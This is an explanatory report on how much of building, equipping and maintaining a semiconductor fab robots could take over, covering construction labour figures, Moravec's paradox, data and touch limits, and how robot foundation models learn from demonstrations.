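# Can robots build, equip and repair factories?

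## What physical work does it take to build and equip a factory?

To build a factory, construction crews prepare the ground, raise the frame and put in the ducts, wiring and pipes. Installers then bring in the production machines, connect them and adjust them until they make good products. Technicians repair and replace equipment for as long as the factory runs. People do nearly all of this work with hand tools or from the cab of a crane or excavator.

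Robots have worked inside factories since the 1960s, welding car bodies, loading presses and, in chip plants, carrying silicon wafers between machines. But people first have to build the hall and bolt the robots to its floor. How fast industry could expand depends partly on whether robots could also do this earlier work and the later repairs. A plant can't make anything until someone has wired it, however quickly engineers or AI systems can design it.

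A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a useful example, partly because a company that takes public money to build one has to disclose a lot about the construction. It is also an extreme example, because fabs need purer gases, cleaner rooms and more delicate machines than most factories. Difficult installation probably makes up a smaller share of the work of building a furniture plant.

The memory-chip maker Micron broke ground on a campus of up to four fabs at Clay, New York, in January 2026, according to American Compass' *Case Study* of the building unions involved. NIST's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, the federal review of the plans, describes the early stages of construction in detail. Builders' and chipmakers' accounts of other sites describe the later stages.

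### Ground, foundations and frame

The soil at Clay cannot support large buildings. Micron therefore plans to clear 445 acres of trees, dig out 1.5 million cubic yards of soil and bring in 9 million cubic yards of fill and other aggregate. The plans include a rail spur to keep trucks off the local roads. Two machines there would unload sixty rail cars a day onto conveyor belts, which would carry the material over a road and onto the site.

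Operating engineers, the tradespeople who drive earthmovers and run cranes, do much of the work at this stage. An excavator operator repeats the same cycle (dig, swing, dump, return), pausing to check the ground level against the plan. Digging sometimes uncovers an unexpected wet pocket or boulder.

Foundation crews then drill piers into bedrock and pour concrete slabs, and other crews lay utility lines underground. Carpenters build the formwork, the moulds that hold wet concrete in shape. Ironworkers place steel reinforcing bars and tie them together where they cross, stooping much of the time. The structure at Clay will be precast concrete, so a crane will lower each piece while workers steer it the last few inches and fasten it. Crews enclose the building from the lower floors upward. NIST estimates that the foundations, shell and other exterior work take about a year per fab, and says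 a significant portion of the work happens inside the shell.

### Ducts, wiring and pipes

Each Clay fab covers about 1.2 million square feet of ground. Half is cleanroom, the filtered space where the machines make chips, and the other half holds supporting infrastructure and utilities. A central utility building, water treatment plants and a yard that separates nitrogen, oxygen and argon from the air surround the fab. Everything they supply reaches the production machines through ducts, wires and pipes. Builders call installing these mechanical, electrical and plumbing work, and crews at Clay start it on each floor once that floor is enclosed.

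Sheet metal workers make and hang the ducts. In Arizona's chip plants, they also do a lot of work on filtration and on scrubbers, which clean exhaust gas, according to *Arizona chip plant megaprojects create hundreds of jobs for sheet metal workers*, published by their union, SMART.

According to American Compass, electricians train to bend conduit (the metal tube that protects the wires), install raceways, pull and terminate wire, ground equipment, install switchgear and panels, and find faults. In an ordinary hour, an electrician might read the drawing, find the layout mark, go up on a lift and discover that a duct crosses the planned route. She would then measure a way round it, bend a length of conduit, hold it up, take it down, correct the bend and clamp it in place. Later someone would pull the wires through, strip the ends and fasten each one in its terminal. Even beginners need some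 of this judgement. A job advertisement from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, *Junior Electrical Technician*, lists a year of electrical or construction experience, the ability to learn from drawings and layout marks, and the strength to lift materials and work from ladders.

Pipefitters read drawings, cut and join pipe, hoist it and its valves into position, and test the result under pressure. The union training centre in Syracuse has added training for fab work in cleanroom tube bending and orbital welding, in which a motorised head carries the arc around the tube. A person still has to cut, clean and align the tube before the machine welds it.

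Cleanliness requirements change how everyone building a semiconductor fab works. In Bechtel's *Accelerating semiconductor fab construction*, a manager explains that the contractor has designed mock-ups and bought extra pipe so fitters can practise at their local training centre before they first see a fab.

### From the mains to a working machine

The builder JE Dunn divides a chip fab project into base build, process laterals and tool install ("tool" is the industry's word for a production machine). By the end of the base build, fans hold the building at positive pressure, so air leaks outward and keeps dust from getting in. Laterals are the utility lines that branch off the mains and end at a point of connection for each machine. Their sizes and routes depend on which machine will stand where. JE Dunn complains that installation teams often join a project too late, and that their requirements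 then derail work already under way. Contractors typically mount the lateral pipes on racks off site and install each loaded rack as a unit. Every connection point has to pass a quality check before a machine can be connected to it.

The machines arrive in crates, and some are enormous. Intel's *Updates* on its construction projects describe plans for an elevator at its Oregon site that can carry 65,000 pounds, for the heaviest parts of its newest lithography scanners, which print circuit patterns on wafers. Installers uncrate each unit, move it along a cleared route, set it in its marked position and level it. They work slowly because the machines are expensive and delicate.

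The next step is hook-up, which means connecting a production machine to power, gas, water, exhaust and data. Crews do part of this work under a raised floor, where they have already installed some of the connecting lines. JE Dunn describes three safety sign-offs. The first normally covers power and some gases, and lets engineers from the owner and the machine's vendor start setting up. The second covers chemicals and certain other gases, and the third covers the highly flammable and toxic ones. During hook-up, a pipefitter can spend an hour on a few joints, mostly on alignment, cleaning and leak checks.

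Commissioning means checking, adjusting and testing installed equipment until it is fit for production. A technician runs a test, compares the reading with the specification, changes a setting and runs it again. If the reading stays wrong, the technician must work out whether the sensor, the valve or the wiring is at fault. This work can continue after a factory comes online. At Intel's Fab 34 in Ireland, the second and last module came online at the beginning of 2025, but equipment commissioning continued afterwards, with fewer than 1,000 tradespeople left on the project, according to Intel's *Find Out More About the Leixlip Campus*.

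Upkeep then continues for decades. McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent* estimates that a leading-edge fab employs about 950 to 1,200 technicians and 1,100 to 1,350 engineers, though not all of those technicians do repairs. To replace a worn pump, a technician isolates it, makes the lines safe, undoes the fittings, swaps the unit and tests for leaks. Faults can occur at any time, and a TSMC advertisement for a technician in Phoenix specifies twelve-hour shifts, periods of night work and weekends on call. NIST also expects about 300 construction workers to remain at Clay at full production, because each new generation of memory chips requires changes to the plant.

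### Hours, headcount and cost

The best public figure for working hours comes from Intel's two-fab site in Ohio. Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* reports that crews there had worked more than 6.4 million hours by January 2025, on jobs that included underground pipes, utility trenches and over 200,000 cubic yards of concrete. The total has since passed 10 million hours, according to *Intel in Ohio*, a page from JobsOhio, the state's economic development corporation. That is about 5,000 people working full time for a year. Crews installed the first major structural truss on the first fab in October 2026, and most of the site's interior work remains, so the final total will be higher, probably much higher. Vendors' marketing gives totals for finished leading-edge fabs, but these are hard to trace to any company or government record.

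The Clay plans allow a rough cross-check. NIST expects about 4,200 construction workers on site daily during a peak of roughly six months for each fab. That peak alone would take between 4 and 8 million hours, depending on whether crews work five eight-hour days a week or seven ten-hour ones. ConstructConnect reported that the final review, in November 2025, kept the 4,200 figure and pushed back the first fab's opening by two to three years. The site is still well short of that peak. SMACNA's *Micron Project Expected to Reach 3,000 Construction Workers* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for reaching 3,000.

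Other sites have more workers. Joycelyn Yue of the construction company Skanska, writing for the industry body SEMI, puts a large project at around 10,000 workers a day. AZ Big Media's *TSMC Arizona tops out second Phoenix fab* quotes TSMC's Arizona president thanking "nearly 12,000 trade workers on this site each day" when the second fab there reached its full height. Much of the difference from Clay may come from scheduling, since TSMC had two fabs in progress at once and Micron intends to build one after another. Job totals in government announcements are a poor guide to how many people work on a site on a given day. NIST's figure of "over 20,000" construction jobs for TSMC's first three Arizona fabs, for example, counts "accumulated" jobs.

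Figures by trade are much scarcer, and the two given here don't show how hours are split between trades. Yue says mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems can account for roughly 25% of a fab's total construction cost. That presumably includes chillers, switchgear and costly pipe as well as wages, so these systems' share of hours could be higher or lower. Yue also treats machine installation and utility connection as a separate phase, and it is unclear whether the 25% covers any of it. SMART counted over 400 sheet metal workers at TSMC's Arizona site. That is between 3% and 4% of the 12,000 people there, but the two counts may come from different months.

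### Too few skilled workers

Yue calls skilled labour the biggest constraint on the semiconductor boom, ahead of capital and technology, and names electricians in particular because data centres compete for them. As a builder with jobs to fill, Yue has some reason to put this strongly. There is less at stake in the Clay review, which also suggests that labour is scarce. It finds that about 2,000 local workers may be available for each phase, less than half the number needed at the peak, so the rest would have to travel.

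McKinsey's *Strategies for building US semiconductor fabs*, written early in the current boom, estimated that the United States needed 200,000 to 300,000 more skilled workers, such as electricians, welders and pipefitters, to complete about $400 billion of planned projects in chips, batteries and similar industries. Training cannot close this gap quickly because a union apprenticeship typically takes four to five years. Experience is also scarce because, before this boom, the country had gone more than twenty years without large-scale fab construction, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*.

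More recent press reports, from 2026, projected a shortfall of up to 157,000 workers in the US chip industry by 2030. Hsiao (2026), in *US chip factory buildout faces possible delays as labor shortage nears 157,000*, presents it as a shortage of skilled workers that could slow plant construction. Morales (2026), in *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall*, describes a need for engineers and technicians. Those are largely the people who run and maintain a fab, so the figure should not be taken as a count of missing electricians and pipefitters.

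### How much of the work is unstructured?

Robots do best where nothing changes from one repetition to the next, so the important property of each task is how much it varies. A task can vary in its location, parts, access for workers, order of steps, or conditions that stay hidden until the work begins. Based on the task descriptions, the stages sort roughly as follows.

| Task | What stays much the same | What varies |
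|---|---|---|
| Moving fill | Material, digging cycle | Hidden ground conditions |
| Reinforcing bars, precast pieces | Parts, order of steps | Place, weather, crane access |
| Ducts, conduit, pipe | Types of fitting | Place, access, what other crews have already hung there |
| Lateral racks | Parts, made to a drawing | Access, fit with the mains as built |
| Machine move-in | Route, once clear | Size, weight and balance of each machine |
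| Hook-up | Order of the safety sign-offs | Place, parts, access under the floor |
| Commissioning | Test procedure | Which test fails, and the hidden cause |
| Repair | Design of the machine | The fault, wear, access, order of steps |

Work is unstructured when its location, parts and order of steps vary and cannot be fixed in advance. Repair and fault-finding during commissioning are fully unstructured. Hook-up and much of the wiring and piping are partly unstructured, while earthmoving and slab work are mostly structured.

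Unstructured work probably dominates once the shell is closed, but the public figures are not enough to confirm this, and some are evidence against it dominating the whole job. Ohio's crews worked millions of hours on trenches, buried pipe and concrete before the main structure went up, so the more regular early stages are a substantial part of the work. Irregular trades also include repetitive tasks. An electrician in a 600,000-square-foot cleanroom may put up the same bracket hundreds of times, with only the position changing, and Micron's four fabs are to share one layout.

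According to McKinsey's analyses of construction projects, workers spend on average about 30% of their time on "important and effective work", against about 60% in manufacturing. If that holds for fabs, skilled handwork fills less than a third of the paid hours, and a good part of the remainder is downtime. A machine that only brought the right parts to the right place might then save a lot of labour, even if it did none of the skilled work. But some of the waiting happens because the work is unpredictable, as when one crew finds another crew's duct in its way. A log of hours by task from a finished fab would show how much labour such a machine could save.

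### Terms for what robots do

How much a robot can do on such a site depends heavily on who or what controls it. A scripted robot repeats movements that someone programmed in advance, like the arm that passes wafers in and out of a production machine all day. An autonomous robot perceives, decides and acts without a person controlling its movements. In the fab, it would find the half-blocked route for a conduit and work out the bend itself. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements from a distance, as when a technician outside a gas room steers an arm to close a valve inside. A video of an arm closing a valve can look the same in all three cases, so it is important to ask who or what was in control.

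Manipulation means moving, joining or changing objects by touching them, such as pushing a wire into its terminal. It doesn't include moving around among objects, so a cart does no manipulation while it carries conduit across the cleanroom. Tradespeople on a fab site spend much of their skilled time on manipulation.

Transfer is a robot's success on objects, places or tasks it was not trained on. Suppose a robot learns to connect the cooling lines of one vendor's machine in Fab 1. It has transferred the skill if it can also connect the cooling lines of another vendor's machine in Fab 2, where the fittings are different and there is less room to reach them. Without transfer, robots would need new training for the work in each row of the table above at almost every position in the building.

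The success rate is the share of attempts in which a robot completes the whole task. A robot that completes 950 of 1,000 attempted wire terminations has a success rate of 95%. An electrician then has to find and redo the other 50 before anyone can safely switch on the power.

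## Why would easy-looking physical work be hard for robots?

A beginner can learn to push a wire into a terminal in a few minutes, while proving a new theorem takes years of study. The order of difficulty has been closer to the reverse for AI. People still did the wiring in August 2026, although AI systems had by then begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

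This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers perform as well as adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

Programs of the 1960s proved theorems and solved calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. But Moravec recalled in *The Universal Robot* (1991) that the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

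Factory arms were already welding cars by then, which is consistent with the paradox. An arm on an assembly line meets nearly identical conditions each time, as Moravec pointed out in *Mobile Robots* (1984), so engineers can give it a special gripper and a fixed routine. A robot that travels keeps encountering things nobody planned for, and so would a robot wiring a fab.

The paradox is only an observation, and people often conflate four different explanations for it: evolution, computing power, training data and the physics of contact. It matters which is right because they imply different remedies.

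### Evolution

Moravec's best-known explanation was that natural selection has been refining animals' ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old. He called such reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". We also use the older skills without conscious attention. An electrician can recite the rule for spacing clamps, but she can't explain how her fingers keep a screw from going in crooked, so a programmer can't turn that knowledge into instructions.

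A skill's evolutionary age can't be the whole explanation. Erdil (2024), then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil adds that getting better at the skill must also have helped animals survive and reproduce. Selection then leaves nearly everyone good at it, and people mistake it for easy because they judge difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the rest.

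Erdil turns this into a rough forecasting rule: the more the best people at a task outperform the median person with the same training, the sooner AI should automate it. Erdil therefore expected AI to automate mathematical research, software engineering and novel writing early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later.

Two years later, the order has held. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and nothing similar has happened in plumbing. But this is weak evidence for the evolutionary explanation in particular. Software also has huge amounts of training data, so anyone who blamed robots' difficulties on missing data would have predicted much the same order.

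Computer vision fits the evolutionary argument less well. Sight is ancient and unconscious, and researchers used to count it among the hard problems. Around 2012, deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on examples) suddenly improved object recognition, without anyone having to explain step by step how people see. People's inability to describe their old skills seems to be a serious obstacle to programming a machine by hand, but a much smaller one to training it on examples.

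In the building trades, the evolutionary argument suggests that machines should take over the recently invented parts of a job before the ancient ones. Orbital welding fits this, since a machine already makes the weld but a person still has to prepare the tube. The argument also helps explain why the four or five years of an apprenticeship understate how much a robot has to learn, since apprentices can already grip, balance and reach when they start.

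### Computing power

Moravec also argued that perception needs far more computing than reasoning does, and put numbers on it. The calculation in Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) starts from the retina, which makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second

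The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second. Until around 1990, roboticists' computers ran about one million per second, which was enough to play checkers but far too few for vision.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, doubted that a lack of processing power was the main problem. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that existing ideas could produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power.

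Moravec's argument came with a dated forecast. In 1991 he predicted that "universal robots", running on a billion operations per second, would arrive between about 2000 and 2010. Among other jobs, they would do light mechanical assembly, clean bathrooms, tune up particular makes of car and do detailed earthmoving and stonework. The universal robots did not arrive, although the computing power was available on time. By 2004 the company Seegrid was building self-navigating vehicles that could run roughly a billion operations per second on board, according to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

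Computers have since reached the higher figure too. Erdil estimates that the brain performs between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations per second, by multiplying its 100 trillion synapses by 1 to 100 firings per second. A single H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, has similar computing power. Yet a robot connected to a data centre still can't do an electrician's job, so computing can't be all that is missing.

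More computing power was still necessary, because deep learning was not practical until fast graphics chips were available. In 1991 Moravec had listed neural networks among the fads that produce a showcase demonstration and then stall on real problems. But neural networks became the method that used the extra power, and they need many examples to learn from.

### The missing data

The text and pictures on the web contain very little about how to move. Nobody posts instructions on how to angle an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because readers already know how and the writer couldn't put it into words. A robot needs recordings that pair what its cameras saw with what its motors did. Developers have to build these datasets because, as Lambert (2023) put it in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, they "can't really scrape datasets for robotics".

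Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. (Someone reading 240 words a minute without sleep would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time, roughly the size of such a collection.) The largest set of robot data collected by teleoperation contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots working together had produced in under a year. At one year of data per year, collecting as much robot data as the model was trained on would take 100,000 years.

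Goldberg doesn't expect the wait to be that long, and its length depends heavily on how many people are recording data. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says that eight hours of teleoperation yields eight hours of data. At that rate, 100,000 years of data would take about 876 million hours to record. If 100,000 operators each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would finish in a little over four years. At $30 an hour, their wages would come to about $26 billion. That is a lot for a robotics company, but AI developers already spend sums of that size on data centres.

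Varied training data would be harder to get than a large amount of it. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted over 100 million packages. That is far more than the largest teleoperated dataset, but it would not teach a robot to bend conduit, because the sorting task and its surroundings hardly change.

Video and simulation are cheaper sources of training data, but they also have problems. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images. Simulated practice works well for walking and acrobatics but badly for handling objects.

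Goldberg's solution is to sell robots that already do one job well, using conventional engineering where learning falls short, and to collect data as they work. Waymo does this with driverless taxis and Ambi with package sorters. Starting this way would be harder in the trades. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour and customers still find them useful, but a robot that left a few electrical terminals loose every hour might cost more than it saved. Goldberg calls the trades "very safe" from robots for a long time.

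### Can more data cure it?

Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robot foundation models (large neural networks trained on many robot tasks and then adapted to particular ones), agrees with much of this explanation but is more optimistic about solving the problem. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) treats the paradox as a problem of scarce data. People can't program physical skills because they don't consciously understand them, but machines can learn them wherever enough data exists.

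To avoid collecting a huge dataset for every task, the researchers use a vision-language-action model, a robot foundation model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The model gets general knowledge from the web and basic physical skills, such as holding and wiping, from a wide range of robot tasks. It should then need only fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of task-specific data, to learn a new task. In the company's own trial, a model prepared this way succeeded in about half its attempts at a set of household chores, while a model without the training on robot tasks succeeded in none.

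The comparison is good evidence that experience on other tasks helps. If it keeps helping, the trades might need far less than 100,000 years of recordings. People become dexterous within a couple of decades, which also suggests that the figure is too high. Erdil infers that the brain must have better learning algorithms than current AI for some tasks, so better algorithms could also close part of the gap.

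It is still uncertain how far the learning transfers, for example whether a model trained mostly in kitchens and warehouses would be much use above a cleanroom ceiling. Lambert thought in 2023 that moving a robot to a new environment was much harder than moving a language model to a new language. Roboticists were still divided in 2025, when six of them held a formal debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation", according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*.

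### Touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the Roomba vacuum cleaner maker iRobot, thinks many companies are collecting the wrong data to train humanoids, which are robots with roughly human shape and size, on legs or wheels. Tesla and Figure, for example, were planning to teach theirs from video of people at work. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, Brooks argues that video leaves out touch, and that people depend on touch to use their hands.

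Two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden show how much lighting a match depends on touch. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after researchers have numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Muscles and tendons separately sense force.

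Brooks also argues that machine learning lacks the groundwork for touch that it had for speech, images and text, because no comparable technology exists for recording touch, storing it and playing it back. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models all succeeded by learning from large datasets, but engineers first put each signal into a suitable form. For speech, they cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, drawing on decades of research into what a telephone line must carry for a listener to understand. For images, they used networks modelled partly on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. For text, they could build on writing itself.

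Teleoperation only partly fills the gap. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says the usual set-ups lack force feedback at the wrists, fine control of the fingers and a sense of touch. Holson guessed from videos that their precision was about 1 to 3 centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels, but many electrical terminals have openings only a few millimetres wide. The guess may already be out of date, since Physical Intelligence's robot later used a key.

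Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, though he has also spent decades building humanoids.

Brooks's evidence suggests that losing fingertip touch makes some work slow rather than impossible, and it supports that narrower claim better than it supports the date. The woman with numb fingertips in the film did light the match, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand and the film shows only one person doing one task. An electrician wiring an open panel could make up for much of the missing touch by looking, but a technician reaching behind a pump or under a raised floor often can't see the fitting. Touch sensors could also supply the missing data. Brooks himself praises an MIT device in which a person's gloved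 hand moves a robot hand with sensors in its fingers and palm.

### Contact

Even with good sensors, handling objects leaves less room for error than walking. If a walking robot puts its foot down a centimetre off, it can usually correct itself on the next step. Goldberg notes that when a robot handles a glass of water, an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether it carries the glass or drops it. The outcome depends on how edges meet, how materials bend slightly and how friction changes with microscopic roughness. Engineers can't measure or model these details accurately, so robots that do well in simulation often fail with real objects.

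Stiff, heavy robots make the problem worse, because a small error in position can produce a large force. One solution, more than forty years old, is to program the arm to behave as if it had a spring and a shock absorber attached, so that it can, for example, press a marker against a whiteboard without crushing the tip. But this takes a lot of advance knowledge about the robot and the task, according to the roboticist Scott Kuindersma in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). Another solution is to move slowly. Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, dances fluidly but moves much more slowly when it grasps car parts.

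Of the four explanations, contact best fits the last decade of progress in robotics. Walking and grasping are both ancient skills, and Moravec listed mobility among the hard problems in 1988, but robots' walking has since improved much faster than their grasping. In 2015 the best humanoids constantly fell over. Engineers have since taught robots to run and do backflips through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, mostly in simulation. "The mobility is really, really good," Goldberg says in A3's *Marketing's Paradox*, "but the dexterity is still really far behind." Contact explains this difference, while the evolutionary argument gives no obvious reason for it. Contact also explains part of the data gap, since simulators can produce endless practice for legs but not yet for hands.

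Walking isn't completely solved either. In early 2026 Quanta's reporter asked Kuindersma and Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics whether their leading humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," said Hurst. Kuindersma warned against overstating the need for force control, because plenty of useful tasks can be done without it.

If this argument is right, robots on a building site should succeed first at jobs where small errors do little harm, such as carrying materials or marking a floor. They should have more trouble starting a screw thread, seating a wire or lining up two ends of a tube.

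### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks people should stop using Moravec's paradox to make predictions. He wrote in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, that nobody had ever tested it. A test would rate how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for AI, then plot one rating against the other.

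Narayanan argues that researchers see a pattern in which tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa, because they ignore tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and nobody finds them worth discussing. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and few serious researchers work on them. The remaining tasks are hard for only people or only machines, so anyone who looks only at those will find the pattern whether or not it holds for tasks in general.

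He also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may be recent, but it builds on much older abilities, and abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could acquire. The programs that impressed Moravec worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, had already called the idea a myth in 1983.

The criticism that the examples are selected seems right, and it undermines any general law that what is easy for people is hard for machines. It is a weaker objection to the specific claim that handling objects is hard for robots. Roboticists have been trying to get machines to manipulate varied objects since 1961, so that difficulty is well documented.

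Narayanan's more important warning is that the paradox can give "false comfort". It gives no reason to think robotics will stay hard, and researchers once said similar things about vision. So Goldberg's confidence that the trades are safe for a long time has to rest on what he knows about data and physical contact. Narayanan adds that new technology usually takes a long time to spread, even after a breakthrough.

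### Could an AI that does remote work also run machines?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks robots will follow once AI is good enough at other work. His argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to it. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job would need real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and the ability to keep learning, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require them. With those skills, he argues, it could also operate machinery.

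Binder's argument depends on which jobs "every" covers. Some people already operate machines remotely. If their jobs count, then an AI that can do every remote job can run machines by definition, and the argument doesn't show how hard such an AI would be to build. If only desk work counts, the argument requires desk work to teach the same skills, which is doubtful for control. An animator can redo a frame and an engineer can rerun a calculation, but a robot has a fraction of a second to react when a part starts to slip. However, an AI that could do all desk work could also do much of a roboticist's job, which might speed up progress on simulators and training methods.

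Binder also claims that hardware is not the limit. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have also done skilled work by teleoperation, including handling radioactive material since the late 1940s, building underwater structures and performing surgery. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, makes the same point in Quanta, calling today's hardware "incredibly capable" when a person controls it. If a machine fails at a task when software controls it but succeeds when a person does, it needs better control.

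That reasoning covers only tasks that people have done by teleoperation. Binder says that remote control was worthwhile only when a person could not be present, so the examples come from unusual places and are weak evidence about pulling cable through a crowded ceiling. Hardware has also held robots back until recently. Sangbae Kim, who developed the springy electric motors now common in legged robots, told Quanta that robots with conventional motors broke when their software made mistakes, which made trial-and-error learning impractical. Agility Robotics' *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* also argues that hardware matters, though the company sells robots and has an interest in saying so.

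Teleoperation is at least partial evidence against Brooks's view on touch, because operators often get the job done while feeling little or nothing of what the machine touches. Binder adds that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. But operators and amputees have handled objects all their lives, and can tell from the way a wire bows roughly how hard they are pushing it. An AI would have to learn this from somewhere, so the data problem remains.

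A successful teleoperated job also doesn't show that the machine was fast enough to be worth using. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked at a quarter of human speed, like the woman with numb fingertips, it would take about 24 weeks. That would still be a good investment, so slow robots may still be worth using.

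The price is less certain, because Binder's figure is for a humanoid built in the same numbers as cars, and the machines already proven in surgery or under the sea are different and usually much more expensive. Hands are a particular worry. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed robot fingers with the strength, toughness and working life that industry needs, which is why most factory robots still use simple grippers or suction cups. Binder expects simple grippers to be enough for a capable AI, and thinks tools could be mounted directly on a robot's arm. That may work for drilling or welding, but it is less clear that it would work for feeding a bundle of wires into a crowded cabinet.

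## How far has robot learning come?

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment for Epoch AI, reports that by early 2026 every leading company working on difficult household and factory tasks was building on a robot foundation model instead of training a separate model for each task. Robots running these models have unlocked a door with a key, folded laundry in unfamiliar homes and potted a plant after being shown one video. But the robots often fail, and nearly all the published figures come from the companies that make the models.

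### How the models work

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, shows how developers build a vision-language-action model. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7* that they started with a vision-language model, which is software that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. They used a version of Google's Gemma with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Such a model can already tell a peeler from a carrot, though it can't move anything. The roboticist Benjie Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that training for a new task therefore doesn't have to start with working out what geometry is.

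Demonstrations come next. An operator teleoperates a robot through a task, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images, the position of each joint and the commands that went to the motors. Training then adjusts the model to make the operator's recorded movements as probable as possible. In rough notation, it maximises the average over all recordings of:

log P(next 50 movements | recent images and joint positions, instruction)

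In other words, the model learns what an operator would probably do next in a situation that looks like this one.

The model predicts movements in short chunks. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk of 50 movements lasts one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before the model predicts a new chunk from fresh images, which happens two or three times a second. Working in chunks keeps the motion smooth while the computer calculates the next movements.

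A smaller part of the network produces each chunk by starting with random numbers and refining them in five passes. There is often more than one good way to move, and this method lets the model pick one instead of averaging them. If half the operators reached round a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that averaged their movements would knock it over.

For difficult tasks, developers usually then fine-tune the model. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

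Earlier training on other tasks seems to matter most when demonstrations of the new task are scarce. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, in which a fine-tuned general model did at least as well as single-task models on nearly all tasks. But *Introducing S1*, published in August 2026 by Skild AI, which makes robot foundation models, says other research has found that a model trained from scratch can catch up if it gets enough demonstrations covering the task densely. In a factory under construction, where the place and parts keep changing, nobody is likely to have that many demonstrations of each job.

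Some developers collect most of their data without teleoperation. Generalist AI, another model maker, gives people handheld grippers with cameras and records them working in homes, warehouses and factories. Its GEN-1 model, from April 2026, learned from more than half a million hours of this data, and Generalist AI says the main training set contained no robot data. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model that had learned from over a million hours of first-person video of people.

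A million hours is about 114 years, so Goldberg's data gap has narrowed quickly if human recordings count. But these recordings are a weaker substitute for robot data, and a million hours is only about 0.1% of Goldberg's target.

### Why copying errors grow

Suppose a robot is fitting a cover and its gripper drifts 5 millimetres further left than any operator's ever did. The images no longer look quite like anything in the training data, so the robot's next prediction is likely to be worse, which takes it still further from familiar conditions. The training data also contains few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because skilled operators rarely make one.

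A robot's ability to recover from errors strongly affects how many it makes. Suppose its model makes a wrong choice once in 1,000 decisions, and a 100-second task takes 200 decisions. If the robot recovers at once from every error, it makes an average of 0.2 bad decisions per task. If every decision after the first error is also wrong, the average is about 20. With an error rate of ε and T decisions, the expected number of bad decisions is εT in the first case and roughly εT²/2 in the second, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the errors when the robot can't recover.

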